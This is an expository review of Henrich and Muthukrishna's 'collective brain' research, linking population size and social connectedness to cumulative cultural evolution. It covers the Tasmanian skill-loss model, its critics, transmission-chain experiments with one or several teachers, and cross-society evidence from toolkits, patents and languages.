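# The collective brain papers of Muthukrishna and Henrich: innovation and population size

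## How does Henrich's Tasmania model tie skill to population size?

Cultural evolution is the study of how skills, beliefs and technologies change as people learn them from one another. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna argue that innovation depends less on gifted individuals than on how many people learn from one another, how well they are connected and how accurately they copy. Four papers develop this argument. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich built a mathematical model to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have lost useful tools after the sea isolated them. In 2014, Muthukrishna and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory by giving some learners more teachers than others. In "Innovation in the collective brain" (2016), Muthukrishna and Henrich applied it to innovation in whole societies. In a 2018 paper, Muthukrishna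 and colleagues used a simulation to explore whether the same process could have enlarged the human brain.

In this literature, a collective brain is a society or social network seen as a system that produces innovations as its members learn from one another. The result is cumulative cultural evolution, the build-up over generations of skills and knowledge beyond what one person could invent in a lifetime. For example, making a bone-tipped arrow in Tierra del Fuego took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Asocial learning (a person's own trial, error and reasoning) contributes to such a craft, but few people would work out much of it alone.

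The papers call the person a learner copies a "model". Here that person is called a "teacher", to avoid confusion with mathematical models, and the term includes people who merely let others watch. The papers use "sociality" to cover both a population's size and its interconnectedness, meaning how many other people, and which ones, each member can learn from. The most important quantity in the 2004 paper is the effective population size, N, which is the number of people who learn a skill from one another. N can be much smaller than the census population, since only some people practise any one craft, or larger than a local band, if neighbouring bands pick up each other's techniques.

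### The Tasmanian record

People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, probably by walking across a land bridge from Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut the bridge, gradually creating a strait that is now about 200 km wide. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, the islanders' entire toolkit had about 24 items. The men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all the Tasmanian tools and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, many kinds of nets and sewn bark canoes.

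Henrich argues that Tasmanians lost skills, rather than just standing still while the mainland advanced, and his best evidence is their bone tools. These go back at least 18,000 years on the island. At Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone to bone tools rose from 3:1 about 7,000 years ago to 15:1 about 4,000 years ago. The bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago, though his dates for this vary between 3,800 and 3,000 years ago. Wear marks suggest that people had used some of them to make cold-weather clothing, but the Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore loose wallaby skins and greased their bodies.

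Fishing is a more striking example, but the evidence for its loss is less certain. Fish bones are common in deposits from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago, when fish may have supplied a fifth of the meat, and they are absent after 3,800 years ago. Historical accounts describe Tasmanians refusing with disgust the fish that Europeans offered them. But the archaeologist Everett Bassett has argued that the bones came from the guts of butchered seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop. He adds that even if Bassett were right, fishing would only move from "lost" to "never evolved", which he finds equally puzzling for people living on a cool coast. However, his model predicts that skills disappear after isolation, so a skill that Tasmanians never had would support it less, since many other explanations would also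 fit.

Stone tools, meanwhile, improved. They became smaller and finer, and people brought the raw material from farther away. An explanation of the Tasmanian record therefore has to allow for decline and improvement at the same time.

### The model

Suppose each newcomer to a craft picks a teacher to copy, and copies tend to be worse than originals. With only one candidate, the learner copies someone of average skill and ends up below average. With more candidates, the learner can copy the best of them. Henrich's model gives the number of candidates at which the gain from choosing a better teacher outweighs the loss from copying badly.

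The model starts with N people, each with a level of skill z. Every learner copies the most skilled person, which is the most extreme form of skill-biased copying. Each learner's resulting skill is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail to the right. The curve's peak lies a distance α below the teacher's skill, and β sets the curve's spread. A low α means that learners closely reproduce what they copy (high transmission fidelity), and a high β means that they differ widely in what they take from the same teacher (high transmission variance). Most learners fall short of the teacher, but a few in the right-hand tail surpass the teacher by luck or successful experiment.

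To find the change in average skill from one generation to the next, Henrich uses the Price equation, a piece of bookkeeping from evolutionary biology that holds for any system in which some variants get copied more than others:

Δz = Cov(f, z) + E(fΔz)

The Δz on the left is the change in average skill, and f is the share of learners' attention that each person attracts. The covariance term is the gain from choosing whom to copy, and the last term is the average change that copying itself introduces.

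With everyone copying the best person, the covariance term reduces to the gap between the best person and the average one. For N draws from a Gumbel curve of spread β, that gap is β ln N on average. The copying term is the mean error, −α + 0.577β. (The constant 0.577 is Euler's; it enters because the long right tail pulls the mean of a Gumbel curve above its peak.) Adding the two gives

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

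and setting Δz to zero gives the threshold above which skill accumulates and below which it decays:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

Both α and β measure inaccuracy, but they have opposite effects on the threshold. A higher α makes every copy worse by the same amount, even those of the luckiest learners, so the next generation has nothing better to choose. A higher β scatters the copies more widely, and the next generation ignores the failures and copies the best success. With β = 1, raising α from 9 to 10 raises the threshold from about 4,550 people to about 12,400. If α stays at 9 and β rises from 1 to 1.5, the threshold falls to about 230.

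The effect of a shrinking population then depends on how hard a skill is to copy, which the ratio α/β expresses. Take β = 1 and let N fall from 5,000 to 1,000:

| Skill | α/β | Threshold N* | Δz at N = 5,000 | Δz at N = 4,000 | Δz at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 9 | about 4,550 | +0.09 | −0.13 | −1.52 |
| Easy | 7 | about 616 | +2.09 | +1.87 | +0.48 |

The hard skill goes from slow improvement to rapid decay, while the easy one keeps improving, but more slowly. This is how Henrich explains why stone tools improved while bone tools disappeared. He mistakenly writes that the hard skill still improves slightly at N = 4,000, where his formula gives −0.13, but his argument holds for any starting population above 4,550. For Tasmania, Henrich starts with an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants at European contact, excludes children, and divides the rest by sex because men and women practised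 different crafts. This gives N = 1,000, or 800 if the old are also excluded. A pool of 1,000 can sustain skills with a ratio of up to about 7.5.

### What the formula implies

The rate of change depends on the logarithm of N, so every doubling of the pool adds the same 0.69β to it, whether the pool grows from 100 to 200 or from one million to two million. Very large populations should therefore gain little from further growth, and a fall in population should turn improvement into decline only for skills already near their threshold. The logarithm comes from this particular way of modelling copying. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) instead models innovations that combine into further innovations, some of which let the population grow. In that model, the number of cultural traits follows a polynomial in N, and small changes in population have disproportionate effects.

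The model also implies that, with α and β fixed, Δz does not depend on the current level of skill, so a skill improves without limit if the population is above the threshold for that skill and deteriorates without limit if it is below. Henrich nevertheless describes Tasmanian technology as sliding to a new, lower equilibrium, which requires copying to get harder as skill grows. If α rises in proportion to the teacher's skill, for example, the best practitioner's level settles where α equals β(0.577 + ln N), and an 80 per cent fall in N, from 5,000 to 1,000, lowers that level by 18 per cent. On these assumptions, isolation makes tools cruder, but whether a tool disappears depends on whether a somewhat worse version is still worth having.

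When α/β is 9, only about one learner in 8,100 equals or surpasses the teacher, and the average learner ends up more than six standard deviations below the teacher. Few crafts are like that, and the model can sustain such a skill only because the Gumbel curve has such a long tail. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced it with a normal curve and found that Henrich's qualitative result still held, with a somewhat lower risk of loss. Shrinking the population from 5,000 to 1,000 lowers the best learner's skill by about 1.25 standard deviations under the Gumbel curve and by about 0.44 under the normal one.

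Some evidence bears on which curve is closer to the truth. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) cites Bell's study of women in Tonga learning a weaving technique. Their skills followed a Gumbel distribution, and Bell's estimates of α and β made loss plausible where instructors were not skilled enough. The technique had died out in Tonga after European contact, and weavers were reconstructing it from a tattered museum specimen. The study covers one craft in one place, but it directly measures quantities that Henrich has to assume in the Tasmanian argument.

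### Chance and choice as rival explanations

Small populations can lose skills by accident. If eight adults in ten make barbed spears and two make plain ones, the next generation may by chance include fewer barbed-spear makers, and a run of such accidents can end the craft. Archaeologists call this cultural drift. Henrich objects that people's tendency to copy the most skilled should normally outweigh drift, that chance cannot explain the improvement in stone tools, and that there is no reason for chance losses to hit the hardest skills first. His best point is that people who lose a useful tool by accident can invent it again, and Tasmanians had more than three thousand years to do so. In his model, reinvention does not help because a clever individual's tool gets worse as others copy it and disappears before it leaves any archaeological trace.

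Twelve years later, Henrich and colleagues counted a model by Lehmann and others among the results in their favour. In that model, larger populations keep more traits even when learners copy at random, because small populations lose traits more easily by chance. This supports a link between population size and the number of tools people have, but not the specific claim that hard skills decay because too few learners match their teachers.

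The other rival explanation is deliberate choice. Vanderwal suggested that grease and ochre protected Tasmanians from the weather better than clothes did, and Allen suggested that seals and mutton birds made fishing a poor use of time. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which lies ten degrees farther south and has the same incessant cold winds. Its foragers also lived on seals, birds and shellfish and greased themselves, yet they sewed capes and leggings, fished with nets and barbed spears, shot bone-tipped arrows and paddled bark canoes. Such things were evidently useful on a cold, wet coast. The Fuegians were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept up contact with peoples to the north, as Henrich's model would require. But the comparison is much stronger evidence against the climate argument than for his model, because two societies on different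 continents differ in many ways, and it cannot show that numbers and contact made the difference.

Dwight Read, an anthropologist, objected to using the model at all. Henrich (2006) replied to an early critique that he had meant "skill" to include knowledge. In a rejoinder, *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, Read argued that models of this type contradict what is known of hunter-gatherers and that the Tasmanian data do not support this one. The point about knowledge deserves more attention than it got, because a single sliding scale z suits a hunter who throws a little worse than his teacher better than it suits knowing that a bone splinter can serve as an awl, which is closer to all or nothing.

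### Who copies whom

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues made the most sustained criticism of the model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They first challenge the rule that everybody copies the most skilled person. Henrich had defended this rule as conservative, because if skills decay even when learners always find the best teacher, they will decay faster when learners choose badly. Vaesen and colleagues reply that the rule itself produces the link between population size and skill. In simulations, the link disappears when learners copy the majority or copy only a parent of the same sex, and when they copy at random it appears only within a certain range of population sizes. Since several field studies report that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents, Vaesen and colleagues see no grounds for assuming that ancient Tasmanians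 learned differently.

Henrich and colleagues answer that the 2004 paper had already dealt with parents. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the equation there becomes

Δz = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Change is slower, but the threshold stays where it was. Only at p = 0, the case the critics simulated, does accumulation stop altogether.

This defence is broadly sound, but it underestimates the population needed, because multiplying α by p assumes that children copy their parents with no average loss. If a parent's skill is as hard to copy as an expert's, only about pN learners in each generation attempt the best version, and the threshold rises to roughly N*/p. For the hard skill in the table, that means about 9,100 people when half of all learning comes from parents, and 45,500 when nine tenths does. Population size still matters, but the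 size needed depends heavily on p.

Henrich and colleagues make a reasonable case that p is above zero. In their reading of the field studies, children learn the basics from their parents and later turn to oblique learning (learning from other members of their parents' generation) when they see someone clearly better. Aka foragers in central Africa mostly name a parent when researchers ask who taught them, but the same study also records boys learning to hunt from great elephant hunters. The Aka have also recently adopted the crossbow, which the first users cannot have learned from their parents. In the Congo Basin, Aunger compared adults' food taboos with their parents' and found that people had revised theirs after the age of 20. None of this evidence gives a value for p, least of all for toolmaking in Tasmania several thousand years ago.

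The critics' second objection is that lower skill need not lead to simpler tools. They imagine a community that catches 100 fish a day with nets, loses some members to disease and can then catch only 90. It might switch to hand lines, as the Tasmanian story requires, but it could just as well practise more, trade, or accept the smaller catch because it has fewer people to feed. Henrich and colleagues answer that tools often fail all at once. If people forget how to make bowstrings, their knowledge of bow shapes and arrow shafts becomes useless too. Both descriptions fit some technologies, but sudden failure is an addition to the 2004 model, in which skill varies continuously.

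A third complaint is about the word "complex", which Henrich uses to mean "hard to copy" in his argument about Tasmania. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, note that population models define the term in several incompatible ways. When they modeled complexity as interdependence among a tool's parts, population size mattered only under some conditions. According to Henrich and colleagues, the effect of population size returns in that model when learners copy the best person, so the dispute is again about whom people copy.

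### What the Tasmanians kept

The critics have a stronger case on the archaeology. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. The other items on Henrich's list are either things that other people had and Tasmanians lacked, or inferences from the bone tools. Bone points were also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. After Tasmanians stopped making them, they still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and shell necklaces, mined and processed ochre, and passed on a large repertoire of songs, dances and stories. If the hardest skills are lost first, Tasmanians should have lost these before bone points.

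The dispute is partly about how to describe the Tasmanians' canoes. Vaesen and colleagues credit them with seaworthy bark canoes, whereas Henrich describes crude canoe-rafts that women often had to pull along while swimming. Songs and stories may also be poor evidence against Henrich's model, since a whole community practises them together and a learner has many chances to correct a mistake. The baskets are harder to reconcile with the model. Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper, saying that the theory depends little on any single example, and said only that bone tools belong to a wider package of technology. That is a fair point if the bone tools were used to make fitted clothing, because tailoring is much harder than sharpening a bone. But clothing does not survive in the ground, and the evidence for its loss is indirect.

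Vaesen and colleagues also propose a way that population and technological complexity could rise together even if the process in Henrich's model played no part. Larger societies tend to have more specialists, who practise their crafts more and so can manage harder ones. Specialisation shrinks N for each craft, because fewer people take part in it, but the society's technology as a whole grows more complex. *Article for December*, a commentary on the exchange, finds this idea economically sensible and the reply to it evasive. It argues that the critics misdescribe the models when they write of a forced switch to simpler tools, but agrees with them that researchers in this field more often try to confirm one hypothesis than to compare it with others.

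## Do people gain more skill when they can learn from more teachers?

Nobody can observe whom Tasmanian toolmakers copied, but researchers can control who learns from whom in a laboratory. Most use transmission chains, in which one person or a small group attempts a task and newcomers study the results before trying it themselves. The next "generation", which may start only minutes later, then learns from the newcomers' results.

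Henrich's formula gives predictions even for groups this small. With one person per generation, learners have no choice of teacher, ln N is zero, and skill improves only when α/β is below 0.58. With five people to choose from, that threshold rises to 2.19. Five teachers should therefore allow progress on some skills that decline with one, and slow the loss of harder skills.

### One teacher or five

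Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues tested both predictions in *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014). In their first experiment, untrained people tried to draw a symbol with an image-editing program and left written instructions for the next generation. Some chains had one person per generation, and others had five, each of whom could learn from all five predecessors. Over ten generations, the instructions became more effective and the drawings improved in the five-teacher chains, but neither improved in the one-teacher chains.

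The second experiment was about losing a skill. The researchers trained the first generation to tie a system of climbing knots, and later generations learned the knots from their predecessors. Skill declined faster with one teacher than with five. The data that Muthukrishna and colleagues later made public include whether each participant had climbed or sailed before, which could give them an advantage.

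By the final generation of both experiments, everyone with access to five teachers outperformed everyone with access to one. However, the scores of the five learners in a generation were not independent, because they all studied the same five teachers and one unusually clear set of instructions could raise all their scores together.

The experiments varied how many people each learner could copy, so they test interconnectedness. They also bear on population size if people in larger populations have more people to copy, but they may not. If every child in a village learns only from one parent, the village resembles the one-teacher condition, however large it grows. The number of people per generation also rose with the number of teachers, so the results cannot separate their effects.

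Researchers differ on how the learners used their five teachers. Muthukrishna and colleagues report that the image editors integrated information from several teachers. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, reply that participants predominantly copied the most successful one. According to Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, learners knew each teacher's score, and in the knot experiment they overwhelmingly chose to study just one teacher. These accounts are compatible if the image editors relied mainly on the best teacher and added details from the others. In that case, the knot experiment is the closer test of Henrich's model, and the evidence that learners combine information from several teachers comes from the image editors.

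### Arrowheads, jigsaws and paper planes

An earlier experiment, by Derex and colleagues in 2013, was closer still to Henrich's model. They put people in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to make a simple virtual arrowhead and a complex virtual fishing net. Participants could see the other members' scores and copy one member's design at a time, so a larger group gave them more designs to choose from but not more teachers at once. The arrowheads improved and the nets kept their quality only in the groups of 8 and 16. Derex and Mesoudi report in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures* that larger groups were also more likely to keep a variety of tool types. The pattern fits Henrich's claim that harder skills need a larger pool of people, since groups large enough to improve the arrowheads could only maintain the nets.

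Kempe and Mesoudi wanted a task in which learners could easily combine what they saw. They gave 80 students 12 minutes each to do as much as they could of a 100-piece jigsaw puzzle, without a picture of the finished puzzle. The students formed ten chains of four generations, five with one person per generation and five with three. Everyone after the first generation started from scratch but could see the previous generation's unfinished puzzles. The number of correctly joined pieces rose over the generations in the three-person chains (p = 0.01) and showed no significant trend in the one-person chains. In the three-person chains, the total number of different pieces across each generation's three puzzles also rose, which suggests that learners were drawing on more than one predecessor. The result is suggestive but not strong, because each condition had only five chains and was tested separately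 rather than compared directly with the other.

By contrast, *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010) found no benefit from extra teachers when people made paper planes. The researchers recruited 300 people for chains of ten, in which each learner watched one, two or three others fold a plane. Participants had five minutes to observe and five to build, and earned ten pence for every metre their plane flew, about 60 pence on average. Flight distances increased along the chains with one teacher (p = 0.005) and with two (p = 0.016), but not reliably with three (p = 0.145). A direct comparison found no significant difference between the conditions, so the experiment does not show that extra teachers did harm either. The researchers did not randomly assign people to all three conditions, because the data for two teachers came from an earlier experiment.

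Fay, Caldwell and colleagues repeated the task with 543 students over eight generations. After the first generation, each learner studied one, two or four planes, labelled with their flight distances, and then folded their own from memory. As the theory assumes, larger groups produced more varied planes, and the best plane in their first generation flew farther. But between the first and last generations, the average distance rose by 1.21 m with one teacher and only 0.22 m with two, and it fell by 0.23 m with four. The changes with two and four teachers were too small to distinguish from chance, but the difference in trend between smaller and larger groups was clear (p < 0.001). Another 31 people folded eight planes each, working alone, and gained 1.38 m, but this result is not directly comparable because each person in a chain folded only one plane.

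### Why extra teachers did not help with planes

| Task | Fewest teachers or smallest groups | More teachers or larger groups | Could learners concentrate on the best teacher? | Can learners combine solutions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image editing (Muthukrishna and colleagues) | No improvement | Improvement with five | Yes | Yes |
| Climbing knots (Muthukrishna and colleagues) | Fast loss | Slower loss with five | Yes | With difficulty |
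| Virtual tools (Derex and colleagues) | Arrowheads did not improve, nets got worse | With 8 or 16, arrowheads improved and nets held steady | Yes | With difficulty |
| Jigsaw (Kempe and Mesoudi) | No clear trend | Improvement with three | Yes | Easily |
| Paper planes (Caldwell and Millen) | Improvement | Improvement with two, no clear trend with three | Only briefly | Often not |
| Paper planes (Fay and colleagues) | Improvement | No clear change with two or four | No | Often not |

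Paper planes may be easy to make, since the one-teacher chains improved in both experiments, which in Henrich's model requires α/β to be below 0.58. That would explain why one teacher was enough, but not why planes improved less with four. The model predicts that more teachers speed up progress even when a skill is easy, with a gain over one teacher of 0.69β per generation for two teachers and 1.39β for four.

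Learners could also easily identify the best teacher because the flight distances were displayed. Fay and colleagues photographed the planes and had a rater judge how similar each was to its predecessors. The farther a plane had flown, the more closely learners copied it, and this preference did not differ detectably between group sizes.

Fay and colleagues made learners spend a minute and a half on every plane, good or bad, in random order, so learners could not choose which planes to focus on. Derex and Mesoudi, each of whom had run one of the experiments that found a benefit, object that this does not test Henrich's model, which depends on learners choosing whom to copy. They are right about the model, but their objection does not fully explain the result. Learners with four teachers spent as long on the best plane as learners with one teacher spent on their only plane, and the best of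 four was usually a better plane. Learners who ignored the other three should have done at least as well as those with one teacher, so the extra planes somehow interfered with learning.

Caldwell and Millen had attributed the lack of benefit from more teachers to time pressure. In their three-teacher chains, a new person joined and another left every minute and 40 seconds, and the finished planes changed just as quickly. Fay and colleagues gave learners equal time per plane and still found no benefit, so a lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that the extra planes overloaded working memory, which holds only about four items. A plane, its flight distance and the way to fold it already take up at least three. As evidence, they report that planes resembled their predecessors less as the number of teachers rose.

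That evidence is weaker than it looks. The rater judged 1,449 pairs of photographs, which is the number you get by matching each plane with every plane its maker had studied. A learner who copied one of four planes perfectly and ignored the others would therefore get one high similarity score and probably three low ones. Memory overload may still have been the problem, but good selective copying would also lower average similarity.

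Kempe and Mesoudi had already proposed another explanation, that combining two good planes often produces a bad one. The wings of one plane may not suit the nose of another, whereas any correct piece of a jigsaw helps, whoever found it. Fay and colleagues found that planes had more folds when learners had more teachers, as one would expect if people were mixing designs. They accept that this could have contributed to the drop in similarity. Texts seem to be more like jigsaws. In an experiment by Eriksson and Coultas, more of a text survived retelling when each person could read two earlier versions instead of one.

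However, knots and fishing nets are also hard to combine, and a wider choice of teachers did help with those tasks. Learners there could pick one good teacher and ignore the others. Across these experiments, extra teachers helped when learners could either concentrate on the best one or safely add together what several had worked out, and Fay and colleagues' participants could do neither. This explanation fits the results, but it was proposed after they were known, and the tasks differ in many other ways. A good test would be to let plane-makers divide the same six minutes among four planes as they liked. Wilks et al. (2022) also point out that researchers have somewhat neglected the mental abilities people need to benefit from a larger population.

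Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments, from four research groups, that support an effect of group size and two that do not. The supporting experiments use a wide range of tasks, while the other two both use paper planes, so the evidence on balance favours a benefit. But the benefit depends on how people learn. Fay and colleagues point to experiments on invented communication systems, in which larger groups did better when their members interacted in pairs and so had only one partner's signals to evaluate at a time.

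### From minutes to centuries

In Henrich's formula, going from one teacher to five raises skill as much as going from 1,000 people to 5,000. If skill follows a normal curve instead of the Gumbel curve the formula assumes, the first increase raises the best person's skill by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and the second by only 0.44. Experiments with groups of 1 to 16 cannot show which curve describes populations of thousands, and they may overstate the effect of population size at that larger scale.

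A learner also cannot watch thousands of people. Derex and Mesoudi cite a study of two hunter-gatherer populations in which people typically interact with more than 300 adults of their own sex in a lifetime, compared with about 20 for a male chimpanzee. Once a population is much larger than that, adding people gives each learner few new direct teachers, and a good technique has to reach the learner through others. Some mathematical models find that population size still matters when each learner knows only a few people. The transmission chain experiments do not test this, because their learners had access to everyone in the preceding generation or, in Caldwell and Millen's design, to everyone then in the group. Later experiments on partly connected groups come closer to testing it.

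The short sessions and exact scores could bias the results in opposite directions. Students had six minutes to study four planes, while an apprentice can return to several craftspeople over many years, which should make many teachers easier to cope with. But participants usually saw exact scores, whereas a hunter's catch depends partly on luck, so the best teacher may be hard to identify. Caldwell and Millen leave open whether longer observation times would be more realistic, since even in a large population nobody can observe everyone.

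The experiments also involve little accumulated work. Ten people who each spend five minutes folding a plane spend less than an hour in total. In the later experiment, solo participants improved about as much as the one-teacher chains, so those chains did not clearly get beyond what one person could invent. The experiments can show under what conditions learners benefit from more teachers, but they cannot measure how many people it takes to sustain a difficult craft for centuries.

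These experiments also leave out specialisation, since everyone in a chain attempts the same task. *Demography and cultural complexity* argues that more efficient learning is probably a weaker link between population size and complex technology than selection or specialisation. If so, large populations could owe much of their technology to specialisation.

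## What makes one society more innovative than another?

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) attribute differences in how much societies invent mainly to social learning. They argue that the inventors we remember as geniuses mostly combined ideas already in circulation.

### Where innovations come from

Muthukrishna and Henrich name luck, recombination and small improvements as the main sources of innovation. Percy Spencer discovered the basis of the microwave oven when radar equipment melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Charles Goodyear accidentally touched rubber to a hot stove and noticed that it became tougher instead of melting. He could see the value of the accident because he already knew about the rubber industry's problems. At least 22 people had invented incandescent lamps before Edison and Swan made small improvements to them and turned them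 into a commercial success.

The main evidence for recombination is simultaneous discovery. If the ingredients of an idea are circulating, several people can put them together independently. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and both had read Thomas Malthus's essays and Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation* and had travelled among archipelagos. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and three chemists have a claim to discovering oxygen.

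Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that no single genius was indispensable, but it does not show that talent matters little. If a discovery requires both the right ingredients and an ability that one person in a million has, a country of several million people could still produce it twice. Very few of the many people who read Malthus thought of natural selection.

Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that their cases are only examples. They knew of no study that had taken a random sample of innovations and worked out how many came from luck or recombination, so a list of famous accidents cannot show how common such accidents are. Somewhat more systematic studies have traced the components of bicycles and portable radios through successive designs and found that makers repeatedly recombined them.

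### From one skill to a whole culture

Muthukrishna and Henrich take the causes of a high innovation rate from Henrich's 2004 formula, and give each of its three quantities a wider meaning:

| Symbol | Meaning in the 2004 model | Meaning in the 2016 paper | Examples of what raises innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Number of people who learn a skill from one another | Sociality | Larger populations, literacy, the internet |
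| α | How far a typical copy falls short of the teacher | Transmission fidelity (high when α is low) | Teaching, writing, a longer childhood, simpler techniques |
| β | How widely copies of the same teacher vary | Transmission variance | Tolerance of unusual behaviour, willingness to take risks |

The wider meaning of β is the hardest to justify. Muthukrishna and Henrich support it by citing a comparison of 68 countries, in which countries with more varied values and beliefs were also more innovative. But people who disagree about religion may still copy a weaving technique in the same way, so variety of opinion is not a measure of β.

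Muthukrishna and Henrich also draw conclusions about policy. Patents reward inventors but can stop others from building on an invention, and data on drug patents in 92 countries suggest that protection helps innovation only up to a point. Safety nets let people take risks and rely less on relatives, which should widen their networks. The evidence for this comes from studies of bankruptcy law, unemployment insurance and food stamps. Most of these studies count how many people start businesses, which is an imperfect measure of innovation because some new businesses, such as cafés, are seldom innovative.

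The most important addition to Henrich's formula is recombination, which means joining two skills to make a third. The formula leaves this out because it covers a single skill that can only get better or worse. Most pairs of ideas are useless, but the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and 20 ideas can form 190.

The logarithm in Henrich's formula applies to average skill. The total number of inventions should grow faster with population, even if nobody learns from anyone else. As *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* (2023) points out, a larger group will invent more tools because it contains more inventors. If each person invents at a constant rate, doubling the population doubles the total, and if people also combine one another's ideas, the total may more than double. A count of inventions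 therefore supports the collective brain argument only if inventions per person also rise with population.

### Toolkits of islanders, farmers and foragers

The simplest test is whether larger societies have more elaborate tools. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the number of marine foraging tools, and of parts per tool, in ten island societies around the time of early European contact. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef had one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever had 16. Larger populations had more tools, with more parts per tool. Islands suit this test because the sea limits contact with outsiders, which makes an island's population a better guide to N. However, the sample is small, and it includes Hawaii, with 275,000 people.

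Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same pattern among 40 societies of farmers and herders on several continents. Population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of parts. It remained the only significant predictor when they allowed for rainfall and temperature. They took logarithms of both population and tool counts, so their straight-line fit shows that toolkits grow with population, but not that the growth follows Henrich's logarithmic curve.

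Hunter-gatherers do not fit the pattern. In an earlier study of 20 such groups, Collard and colleagues found that population size had no effect, and that toolkits were more elaborate where food supplies were riskier, as judged by temperature and plant growth. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a later study of North American hunter-gatherers that also supported risk as the explanation. But *Risk of Resource Failure and Toolkit Variation in Small-Scale Farmers and Herders* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2012) found no effect of risk among 45 groups of farmers and herders. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, Dwight Read argues that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends on risk combined with how often people move camp. He adds that even the Oceanic data do not support Henrich's model.

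Kline and Boyd think the effect does not appear among continental foragers because the population figures ignore contact with neighbouring groups, and so do not measure N. Collard and colleagues reject this because their figures for farmers ignored contact too, and the effect still appeared. But their farming societies ranged from the small island of Tikopia to Korea, whereas the largest forager group had about 12,000 people. Errors in N matter less when populations differ so much in size. If the effect is logarithmic, it would also be hard to detect among 20 forager groups that are all fairly small. Collard and colleagues suggest that population may matter only above some threshold, or that foragers may share information more freely than farmers do.

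The disagreement matters for prehistory because everyone lived by hunting and gathering until about 12,000 years ago. Powell and colleagues proposed in 2009 that art, projectile weapons and other signs of modern behaviour appeared in each region once its population became dense enough. Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) reply in *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* that the dates match in Africa and the Levant but not in much of Asia. They add that, according to newer genetic estimates, Europe's population was at a historic low when the same behaviour arrived there. The toolkit evidence therefore supports the population claim for farmers and herders, but not for foragers, the group Henrich first used the claim to explain.

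### Patents in cities and counties

Modern data can be used to test whether inventions per person increase with population. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite Bettencourt and colleagues (2007), who found that the number of new patents rises faster than in proportion to a city's population, following a power law with an exponent above 1. If the exponent were 1.2, for example, a city twice as large would produce about 2.3 times as many patents, or about 15 per cent more per person.

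Larger cities produce more inventions per person, as Muthukrishna and Henrich would expect if inventions come from recombining ideas. But Bettencourt and colleagues found that inventors also make up a greater share of the population in larger cities. Living in a large city may make people more likely to invent, as the theory implies, or large cities may attract inventive people and research laboratories from elsewhere. In the second case, the country as a whole might invent no more than before.

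Comparisons over time deal with part of this problem. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) reports that patents per person in American counties doubled in the two decades after a railway arrived. Railways brought new ideas, but also customers, which gave people another reason to invent.

They also describe a study by Winkler and colleagues, then unpublished, that combined American patents with census records from 1880 to 1940. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and the advantage was greater where residents had more varied surnames, which the study used as a sign of differences in cultural background, family tradition and occupation. People with the same surname also patented more when they lived in more diverse counties, so the result is not due only to a few inventive families.

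Inventive people might still choose to live in diverse places. Winkler and colleagues therefore studied immigration that depended on accidents such as famines abroad and the routes of new railways. Larger inflows increased surname diversity and raised patenting by people born in the United States. These results are better evidence of cause and effect than the city data, but immigrants bring labour and demand as well as ideas, and surname data cannot separate these effects.

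In 1924, the United States restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite Moser and San's finding that patenting then fell by two-thirds across 36 fields to which eastern Europeans had contributed, and that patenting by native-born Americans fell by 62 per cent. The native-born decline is the more important finding, because fewer immigrants would mean fewer immigrant patents on any theory.

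### Word lengths in eleven languages

Muthukrishna and Henrich also ran their own test of whether larger communities have more efficient languages. They treat a language as a tool that its speakers gradually improve. In an efficient language, predictable words are short. After "When it rains I bring my", for example, "umbrella" is more predictable than "shotgun", so it carries less information.

Piantadosi and colleagues had already measured this for the 25,000 most frequent words in each of 11 European languages. They defined a word's information content as the average of −log P, where P is the probability of the word given the three words before it. They then calculated how strongly information content correlated with word length in each language.

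Muthukrishna and Henrich found that this correlation was stronger in languages with more speakers. The correlation between its strength and the logarithm of the number of speakers was 0.83 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.57 to 0.95). Related languages are not independent cases, because they inherit words from a common ancestor. Correcting for this lowered the figure to 0.77 (0.50 to 0.91).

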